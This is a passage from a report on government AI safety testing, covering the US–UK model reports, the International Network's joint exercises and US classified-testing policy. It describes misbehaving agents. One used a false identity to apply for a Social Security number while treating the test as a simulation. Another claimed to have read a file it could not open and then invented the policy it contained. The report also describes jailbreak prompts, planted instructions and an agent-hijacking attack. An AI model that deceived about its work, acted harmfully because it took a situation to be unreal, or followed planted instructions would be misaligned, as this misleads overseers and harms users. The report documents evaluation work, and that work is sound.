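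The group was right about the safeguards, but its argument about biology went further than the evidence. Sonnet beat the experts on only one of the five question sets and was clearly weaker on three. The institutes had also not tested whether a jailbroken Sonnet could give correct advice on making a pathogen. The group didn't mention the unpublished British findings, which might have strengthened or weakened its case.

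### Is "redacted" the right word?

Neither report has blacked-out passages or gaps in its section numbering. The word "redacted" appears only in the Sonnet report, in the instructions for the automated grader, which had to give a low score to any reply with redacted or omitted parts. One of the Sonnet report's footnotes contains a pair of empty square brackets, which is almost certainly a missing citation rather than a deletion.

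"Omitted" is therefore more accurate than "redacted". A black bar shows readers where something is missing and roughly how much. These reports have one sentence in place of all of UK AISI's biology work, which could have filled two pages or 50, and the results contain no trace of the specialists' opinions on o1.

### What could a health ministry learn about o1?

Suppose that in late December 2024, the health ministry of a country other than the US or the UK wants to know whether o1 would help a novice make a biological weapon. It has the o1 report but no private contacts at either institute. To find out, it would need answers to several smaller questions.

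| What the ministry needs to know | What it can find in the o1 report |
|---|---|
| Is o1 better at laboratory questions than models already on the market? | Yes or no, within limits: it was about as good as the best reference models |
| Can o1 handle the laboratory skills involved? | Scores on five public question sets, mostly below PhD-level biologists |
| Does o1 know how to make a biological weapon? | No published test |
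| Would o1 refuse to help? | No test of safeguards, and the tested version lacked some protections |
| Would a novice do better in a laboratory with o1? | No experiment with people |

The first row is the most useful because it suggests that o1's release adds little to what the public could already use. But this holds only for the skills tested. A model could be average at laboratory questions and still be unusually good at explaining a dangerous procedure.

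A less obvious problem with the scores in the second row is that they compare o1 with biologists, while the ministry asked about novices. In a made-up example, experts might fix 80% of faulty laboratory instructions, o1 55%, and a novice with a search engine 20%. A report on this test would correctly describe o1 as weaker than the experts, even though o1 would be a big improvement for the novice, at least on paper.

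The ministry also couldn't assume that a model with high scores would make a novice dangerous. Making a weapon involves obtaining materials and doing physical work, which multiple-choice questions don't test. To find out how much o1 helps, the ministry would need an uplift study comparing novices with and without the model, and US AISI had no results from one.

The ministry could at least repeat the American test. LAB-Bench is public, US AISI listed the software packages it gave the models, and OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December. A successful repeat would confirm the scores but wouldn't help answer the ministry's questions about weapons or novices.

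The British findings might contain part of that answer. The ministry would learn from the report only that UK AISI had findings on biology and was not publishing them. It would not learn whether a foreign government could ask to see them.

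## What did the International Network test together?

The International Network ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. Members tested arithmetic and reading comprehension in the first, safeguards in ten languages in the second, and AI agents in the third. Each time, they cared more about learning how to test models together than about the scores. None of the exercises measured whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, but both 2025 exercises included hacking.

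| | First, October–November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (data leakage and fraud), UK (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Names hidden |
| Subjects | School arithmetic, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, hacking | Data leakage, fraud, hacking |
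| Material | Public benchmarks | Public benchmarks and an internal French hacking set | Public benchmarks and ten tasks from Kenya |
| Published scores | Yes, under the model's name | Yes, as "Model A" and "Model B", but none for hacking | Yes, under code letters |

### Arithmetic and reading

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's public model, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether the model can answer questions about a passage without making up answers when the passage doesn't contain them. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages.

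The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0, were probably "saturated", meaning that good models all score so highly that the test can no longer separate them. The members used them anyway because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing, not to produce new results about safety. An easy test suits that purpose because if a model should get about 96% of the questions right and one team reports 90%, that team probably has a fault in its setup.

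On the math benchmark GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples. Yet Singapore got 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to the maximum reply length and the rule a program used to pick the final answer out of the model's working. If a reply reaches the length limit before the model states its answer, for example, the program may find no answer and mark the question wrong.

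After the teams sorted out these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the setup had caused about six in ten of the mistakes first counted against the model. The same fault in a biology test would make a model look safer than it is.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 arose because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much they mattered. The US told the model to reason first and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the other two used basic instructions and no reasoning. Singapore also gave the model four examples.

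| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| US | Detailed instructions, reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

The F1 score combines two measures. On this type of test, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that are part of the correct answer, and recall is the share of words in the correct answer that the model gave:

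F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Henry Tudor" and the model answers "King Henry Tudor of England", its precision is 40%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 score is 57%. A model can therefore lose many points by adding correct but unnecessary words, and telling it to keep answers short can raise its score without improving its reading.

The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to the model's best performance. None of the three scores is the single correct one, and the members found that reporting the whole range described the model more fully.

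Only the US ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American staff had written the worked examples in English for all fourteen languages, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and designed the next exercise around that idea.

### Safeguards in ten languages

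Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members tested whether safeguards that work in English also hold in other languages. They used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download and run.

The full report, dated June 2025, gives the design in detail. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe 699 English prompts from three existing collections:

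- 251 attempts at jailbreaking, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or reveal a password
- 148 prompts about private information
- 100 prompts each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property

The institutes translated these prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran all the tests. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and staff who knew the language did the same. When the model and the staff disagreed, the staff's judgement counted.

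The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, than in English. But the result in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English one. More than 80% of Model A's answers were acceptable, and more than 60% of Model B's. The models were best at refusing to help with intellectual property violations and worst at resisting jailbreaks.

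The reviewers also noticed patterns that an overall percentage hides. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, and a grader that mainly looks for warnings would pass such an answer. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness in those cultures. A grader that looks for a blunt refusal would miss these indirect ones.

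The small gap between English and the other languages is at best weak evidence of a real difference in safeguards. The published results come from a single run, most languages had few reviewers, and some translations kept English names or references to Japanese media figures that made little sense elsewhere. A worse answer in Telugu might reflect weaker safeguards or just an odd prompt.

Although Vij and colleagues name both models, they don't reveal which is Model A and which is Model B. Readers learn that one had much better safeguards than the other, but they can't use that information to choose between them.

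### The hacking test without scores

The second exercise also included hacking tests, led by the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, the set of 40 challenges that US AISI had used to test Sonnet and o1. It also ran an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea translated the benchmarks so that members could see whether the model's hacking skills changed with the language.

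The paper gives the number of attempts (800 on Cybench and 130,000 on the French set) but no success rates. Mistral Large had ten attempts at each Cybench challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt, the same limits as in the American tests. Readers could have roughly compared it with Sonnet and o1 if the Network had published the scores.

The full report doesn't fill the gap because it covers only the multilingual safeguard tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the third exercise, lists the full report as "Evaluation Report 1", so the members may have planned a second volume on hacking.

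The missing scores are, strictly speaking, withheld results. But secrecy probably doesn't explain why the Cybench scores were left out, because anyone can download the challenges and the model and run the test. The paper concentrates on lessons about method, so the scores may have seemed irrelevant. It is harder to tell why the French benchmark's scores are missing, because the paper doesn't describe what that benchmark contains.

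The Network issued two versions of this paper, and they differ on which subjects matter for national security. The version on the Singapore institute's website, dated 10 February 2025, lists "cybersecurity, chemical and biological capabilities, and software R&D". The version for the Paris meeting lists only cybersecurity. Neither version explains the difference, which may be just an edit. But the longer list closely matches the subjects of the US–UK tests, so at least some members had those subjects in mind for the Network's work.

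### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

For the third exercise, the members switched from testing chatbots to testing agents. The Network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States, the Network's tenth member, isn't on the list, and the summary doesn't explain why. The hacking strand still used a version of Cybench and agent software that the US government's CAISI had written and made public. The US remained a member and hosted the Network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

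Singapore led the strand on data leakage and fraud. Seah and colleagues explain that the members chose these risks after looking at earlier research and at harm already happening. Criminals were using generative AI to write phishing emails, and companies were building AI assistants that handle customers' personal information.

The tasks put the agent in three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Example | Safe behaviour |
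|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| The user's request is harmless, but something the agent reads contains a planted instruction | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignore the planted instruction and do the task |
| The user's request is harmless but vague or risky | Post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | Ask the user, or leave the password out |

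Each agent had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, about half on fraud and half on leakage. Most came from seven public benchmarks. Some of these were written for chatbots, so staff rewrote the questions as commands, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The tools only imitated real services, so no agent could steal money.

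Model A, a larger closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open one, passed 23%. In their best languages, they passed 57% and 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, at about 40%, but not for every model or type of task. In the second exercise, the best pass rates had reached about 99%.

The low scores combine unsafe behaviour with poor skill, so they don't mean that agents misbehaved in more than half of the tasks. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The scores come from a single run per language, in which a difference of two percentage points represents only about three tasks.

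Some agents also seemed to detect that the situation wasn't real. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly". An agent may be more likely to do harm when it treats the situation as a simulation, so the test could overstate the danger.

### Can a model judge another model?

The members also tested whether AI judges could replace human reviewers. Two further models, C and D, graded every attempt, and people who knew the language graded the same attempts independently. The members then calculated how often the two disagreed:

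discrepancy rate = tasks where judge and human disagree ÷ tasks that the human could grade

In the exercise, the judge disagreed with human graders on an average of about 23% of the tasks people could grade for Model C and 28% for Model D. The rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D, and was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most types of task.

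In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the human reviewers, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. In one task, an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges considered the request harmless. In other cases, an agent started on a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. Some judges passed it because it hadn't finished, but the human reviewers failed it because it had already done part of the task.

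Errors of this size could change a test's conclusion. If an agent really passes 23 out of 100 tasks and a lenient judge wrongly passes another 20, the agent's pass rate would appear to be 43%, nearly twice the true figure. The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, since reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same attempt or about whether a request was malicious. For example, they found it hard to decide whether it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

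### What the hacking strand taught the testers

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. They tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks that proved much easier. Each model got ten attempts at every task. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the success rate.

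Most of the testers' changes, such as altering the instructions or taking away one of the tools, made little difference to how well the models did. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting.

Doubling the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E hit the 2.5 million limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, while Model F often gave up early and hit it in only 19%. Model E was mostly using tokens without getting closer to a solution, but a tester who saw only the 81% might think it needed a higher limit. UK AISI recommends setting the limit just past the point where extra tokens stop helping, and warns that stronger models may need more.

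On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the same was true of Model E on 39. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises could use Pass@N, as the US–UK tests did.

The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores, as the length limit had lowered Singapore's arithmetic score the year before.

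The summary and the full report disagree about which model did worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random. UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F, while Seah and colleagues say it was Model E. The full report is probably right because it offers an explanation: the testers limited how unusual Model F's word choices could be, but not Model E's. With the models' real names, outsiders could have rerun the test to settle which one it was.

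### Did the third exercise enter a sensitive domain?

The Network did test a sensitive subject, since the hacking strand measured how well models attack computer systems. The second exercise had measured this too, but its scores were not published. The claim that the Network avoided sensitive subjects is therefore true of weapons but not of hacking.

The third exercise still revealed little that could help an attacker. The hacking tasks were already public, and neither model did well on Cybench. The report also focuses on how settings affect scores. If the members had included private challenges, like the 32 that UK AISI used to test Sonnet, they would have had to decide how much of them to describe.

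Hiding the models' names made less difference to security, at least for hacking. Models E and F are open, and so are the benchmarks, so a criminal could run the same tests to compare open models. The names might have been more useful to criminals in the fraud strand, by showing which of two agents was easier to trick, though the report includes clues to the identities of Models A and B, including their relative size and the languages their developers support.

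In its summaries of the exercises, the Network gives the same purpose each time, to improve testing methods, and doesn't mention secrecy as the reason for choosing these subjects or hiding the names. That purpose fits the hidden names fairly well, since a reader can learn how token limits affect scores without knowing the developer. But hiding the names also protects developers from unflattering comparisons, and the documents don't show whether that was a consideration.

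The US–UK reports had been more open, since they named the models when giving Cybench results. The Network ran the same benchmark on models that were already public, but published less about them.

### Singapore and South Korea test for leaks

Two Network members continued the work on agents by themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) describes a joint test with its South Korean counterpart. The two institutes tested whether agents leak private information in ordinary work, when no one is trying to trick them. They chose this subject because other researchers had concentrated on deliberate attacks, and because agents in the third exercise had struggled with harmless requests.

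In this test, "sensitive" data meant information such as passwords, medical appointments and internal company notes, which can hurt a person or a business if they get out. The test did not cover weapons or mass harm.

Each institute ran three agents through 11 scenarios, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, ten times each. The institutes wrote five to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. For example, they asked whether an email contained passwords for software services, rather than whether it contained "sensitive information".

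| Share of runs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every safety criterion, Singapore | 57% | 36% | 14% |
| Met every safety criterion, South Korea | 35% | 14% | 3% |
| Also completed the task correctly, Singapore | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| Also completed the task correctly, South Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but got very different scores, which they attributed to differences in their setups. For example, both used another AI model to play the human user, but South Korea's agent had to decide when to consult it, while Singapore's agent took turns with it.

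The South Korean results include an example of how a safety score can mislead. Models B and C both met about 60% of the safety criteria that applied to them. But Model C often failed before it reached the risky part of a task, so 82% of its criteria never applied. Its score is based on only 47 criteria, compared with 365 for Model B. The institutes published the share of criteria that didn't apply, so readers can see the difference.

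The judge did better than the judges in the third exercise. It disagreed with people on 18% of safety criteria in both countries, and on 6% or 7% of the criteria for completing the task. The narrower questions may have helped, but the models and tasks had also changed, and people checked only a tenth of the runs. The judge also raised false alarms, sometimes counting it as a leak when an agent read private information but didn't pass it on.

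One agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy, so it claimed to have read the file, invented a policy and followed it. The full report from June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* by Baek, Noh and colleagues, covers 12 tasks and adds two kinds of failure: collecting more data than a task requires, and accessing systems or records unrelated to the task. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

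The Singapore institute shared its tasks and software but again withheld the models' names, "in accordance with our previous joint testing practices". This explanation does not include a reason for the practice.

### The Network's 2026 papers

In February 2026, the members published a list of points they agreed on. According to UK AISI, these include that evaluators should explain their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results, and should report their uncertainty. The Network's 2025 exercises only partly meet that standard. Their methods are unusually well documented, but people outside the institutes can't repeat a test without knowing which model was used.

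NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American account of the same paper, puts more weight on national interests. It says CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks.

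The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is for outside organisations that test models with existing benchmarks and automatic grading. Much of its advice follows from problems the members had run into. It advises evaluators to check a judge model against human graders, look for faults with small trial runs, and keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. It also advises them to watch for saturated benchmarks when they assess frontier models. The Network had used such benchmarks in 2024, but only to compare the testers.

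The document leaves out most of the methods that institutes use to test for dangerous capabilities, including red teaming, agent tests, expert assessment and uplift studies, although it says much of its advice also applies to agents. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. After Seoul, they planned to work on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

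On secrecy, the guidance says little beyond advising evaluators that they can keep test questions or answers private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of several posts by members that accompanied the guidance, goes much further. It recommends openness as the default but identifies three things to hold back:

- Test sets that contain dangerous information, especially about weapons or cyber attacks
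- Methods for getting around a model's safeguards
- Some of the questions in any test, so that developers can't train their models on them

The post also distinguishes between audiences. The public would get enough to understand the results, developers would get details of their models' weaknesses, and trusted bodies such as governments could receive sensitive material under suitable controls. For jailbreak methods, it lists Network members as possible recipients. Earlier, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) had argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

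When evaluators can't release a dataset, the Canadian institute wants them to explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps to include invented examples. UK AISI's 2024 hacking tests come close to this standard, but its unpublished biology tests don't.

The Canadian advice is mostly about test questions and attack methods, and it doesn't settle when an institute should withhold a score. Someone could publish a model's success rate on a secret biology test without revealing any questions, but criminals might use the rate to choose a model. The post also has no rule about telling the public that unpublished findings exist. It is one member's proposal, and none of the Network's 2026 papers describes members exchanging sensitive results in this way.

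## Who tests for the most dangerous capabilities, and who sees the results?

In the United States, agencies that handle military and nuclear secrets are responsible for much of the testing missing from the joint reports. They can work in classified environments, which are government computer systems and premises open only to people with security clearance. Developers and other parts of the US government get the most detailed results, while foreign partners and the public get much less. The public has received even less since June 2026, when the Trump administration gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in testing how well models can hack and, according to press reports, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

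### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

President Biden divided the testing between agencies on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), US AISI led the government's unclassified tests of unreleased models and other agencies had to develop classified ones, but companies could refuse both kinds.

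| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US AISI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Biological and chemical weapons | US AISI | None yet; three agencies had to draw up a plan |
| Models that act harmfully on their own | US AISI | None mentioned |

Some tests need a classified environment because the questions are secret. To test whether a model can spot the mistake in a flawed bomb design, for example, officials have to give it the design, which they can't send to a company's servers. The company therefore has to supply a copy of the model that runs on the government's secure computers. The correct answer is also secret, and the score may be too.

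Biden gave the Department of Energy the most detailed instructions. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests and find quick, secure ways to move companies' models into them. The department had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and within 30 days of receiving the model. Where appropriate, staff would also test fine-tuned versions, whose extra training might bring out hidden abilities.

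Work on biology and chemistry was further behind. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and US AISI had 210 days to write a plan for classified tests, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. The deadline was in May 2025, five months after the o1 report. The US government may therefore have had no classified test of o1's knowledge of biological weapons when the report came out, although agencies could have done some work before they had a plan.

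This division of work explains only some of the gaps in the joint reports. Biden's memorandum explicitly kept nuclear risk out of US AISI's remit, which probably explains why the o1 report has no nuclear chapter. The institutes had finished testing Sonnet before he signed the memorandum, so this explains the same gap in the Sonnet report only if the agencies were already dividing the work this way.

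It doesn't explain why there was no chapter on chemical weapons, which US AISI was also supposed to cover. Biden asked the institute to test at least two unreleased models for several dangers, including whether they could speed up the development of "biological and/or chemical weapons". The "and/or" allowed the institute to test biology alone.

US AISI was also meant to bring the results together. Every agency that tested AI systems had to send it the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute had to share its own findings with the president's national security adviser, the developer and, where appropriate, other agencies. It also had to summarise the government's findings for the president at least once a year, but Biden did not require anyone to publish test results.

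All the deadlines for building and running these tests fell after Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

US AISI set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 to put the memorandum's approach into practice. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, with the institute as chair:

- The Department of Defense, including the NSA and the office that manages the department's data and AI
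- The Department of Energy, along with ten of its laboratories
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- The National Institutes of Health

The members contribute expertise and equipment, and together they develop test methods and benchmarks, assess risks, and run red-teaming exercises. This gives a small institute access to specialists it could hardly employ itself, such as nuclear scientists and government hackers. Some of the same agencies lent it people for the o1 tests.

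By May 2026, the taskforce had more than ten member agencies. Its founding members all belong to the US government, so it helps American agencies share findings with one another but doesn't include allied governments. NIST's announcement includes no plan to publish the joint assessments.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements "support testing in classified environments", and specialists from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through TRAINS. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in such environments, but NIST announced only that the agreements allow it.

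Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version may refuse to answer a dangerous question even when it can, so its refusals can hide what a skilled attacker could extract. With a version that has no safeguards, testers don't need a jailbreak like the one British staff used on Sonnet, and don't have to check whether the jailbreak made the model less capable.

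CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST didn't list them or say how many had led to public reports. The two reports with UK AISI are public, and Nextgov/FCW mentions CAISI's finding that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, fell short on accuracy, security and cost.

These three examples are not a full count, and the total may not include DeepSeek. NIST gave the figure while describing its agreements with developers, and it did not name DeepSeek's maker as a partner. One model could also account for several evaluations. Evaluations of unreleased models probably stayed private because a public report would reveal a product the developer had not yet launched.

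It is also unclear whether the terms with Anthropic and OpenAI changed. NIST wrote that the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. That probably refers to the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but NIST named neither company in the announcement. Nextgov/FCW instead took the renegotiated deals to be those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

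The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on 11 May that the link no longer worked and that the department had not immediately responded to questions. According to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI.

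### Security agencies take the lead

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies that the three lead agencies consult.

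Three days later, more than 16 months into his term, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called it "outdated" and criticised its "ideological mandates". Biden had addressed his memorandum to the Commerce Department, among others, but the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is not addressed to Commerce.

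| | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's order and memorandum, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | US AISI (unclassified) and NSA (classified) | Treasury, NSA and CISA (classified), with NIST consulted |
| Nuclear tests | Department of Energy | No agency named |
| Biological and chemical tests | US AISI, with a plan for classified tests | No agency named |
| Sharing within government | All results go to US AISI within 30 days | No such rule |
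| Sharing with developers | US AISI passes on findings | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |

The new memorandum also requires the NSA and the director of national intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI, which they may publish "where appropriate". The memorandum deals mainly with AI systems that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. Testing whether a system is reliable enough for a soldier is different from testing whether it could help a terrorist, and Biden had kept the two separate, so the new methods may do little to replace the tests in Biden's memorandum.

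Nuclear and biological testing may still be happening despite the empty cells in the table. Agencies may be continuing it under their existing powers, and CAISI's agreements with developers are broad enough to cover both subjects. Trump also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, which could assign work that the public doesn't know about.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the June order into effect, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials were unhappy because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's power.

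In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

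In October, the center issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on what developers should do when an AI agent gets out of control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws partly on the center's experience testing frontier models securely. Some lessons from private tests therefore still reach the public, but without the results for any particular model.

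The voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a test took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the review found. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

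### Who receives the results

The amount of detail that an outsider gets depends mostly on how close they are to the test.

| Recipient | What it can get | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Early findings and detailed reports on weaknesses | Classified material |
| Other agencies of the same government | Assessments and feedback, in the US partly through TRAINS | Security clearance and secrecy rules |
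| The partner government | Whatever laws and contracts allow | Its access to the model, and the other government's consent |
| Other Network members | Results of joint exercises | No published arrangement in the Network's 2026 papers for exchanging sensitive results |
| The public | Selected reports and companies' summaries | The choices of everyone above |

A developer can learn a lot from government tests of its product. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf, and attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two new security flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

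CAISI's staff first thought other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day. The public learned of it about two months later, when the attack no longer worked and describing it carried less risk.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse required even closer cooperation. Its testers wanted to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. With that help, they could find weaknesses that an ordinary criminal would have struggled to discover. Some of their reports led OpenAI to change its product or retrain the filters that detect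 dangerous requests.

By the end, according to OpenAI, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts triggered many warnings that would probably have led to a ban. OpenAI presented this as UK AISI's own view, but the company under test wrote the summary and chose what to include. It omits how many attacks succeeded and what information the testers obtained.

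In the same account, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models for more than a year in hacking, "chemical-biological" and other fields related to national security. CAISI may therefore have privately tested at least one of them on chemistry, a possibility the o1 report leaves open. However, "chemical-biological" is a common label for the whole subject, so the phrase doesn't prove that CAISI ran a separate chemistry test. OpenAI included no scores.

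Developers don't have to pass on the test results they receive. OpenAI, for example, left the institutes' evaluations out of its own safety document on o1. Developers also may not learn everything. Under Trump's order, agencies can decide how much of a classified assessment to share, so a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold for hacking without seeing the tasks the model had solved.

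### What the US and UK tell each other

Less is public about what the two institutes share with each other. In their April 2024 memorandum, they said they intended to share information as far as laws and contracts permitted. They also compared findings for the joint reports, so US AISI may well have seen the unpublished British biology results.

The published points of the memorandum don't settle whether it did, or whether British testers can see what the NSA or the Department of Energy finds in classified tests. Secrecy alone wouldn't prevent such sharing, since the two countries have exchanged classified intelligence for decades. A contract could be a greater obstacle if a developer had given one institute access to its unreleased model only on condition that the institute not share the findings.

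In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

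By then, Anthropic had already left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests of one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September to approved American organisations only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He also said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is compatible with the American policy if the US government tested Astra first.

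The order of testing matters because each government can use the other's results to check its own, and their hacking results for o1 differed. If the US tests a model first, it has to make its early decisions without UK results to compare with its own. If the UK never gets the model, it has to rely on whatever the US chooses to share.

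## What have governments published about dangerous capabilities since 2024?

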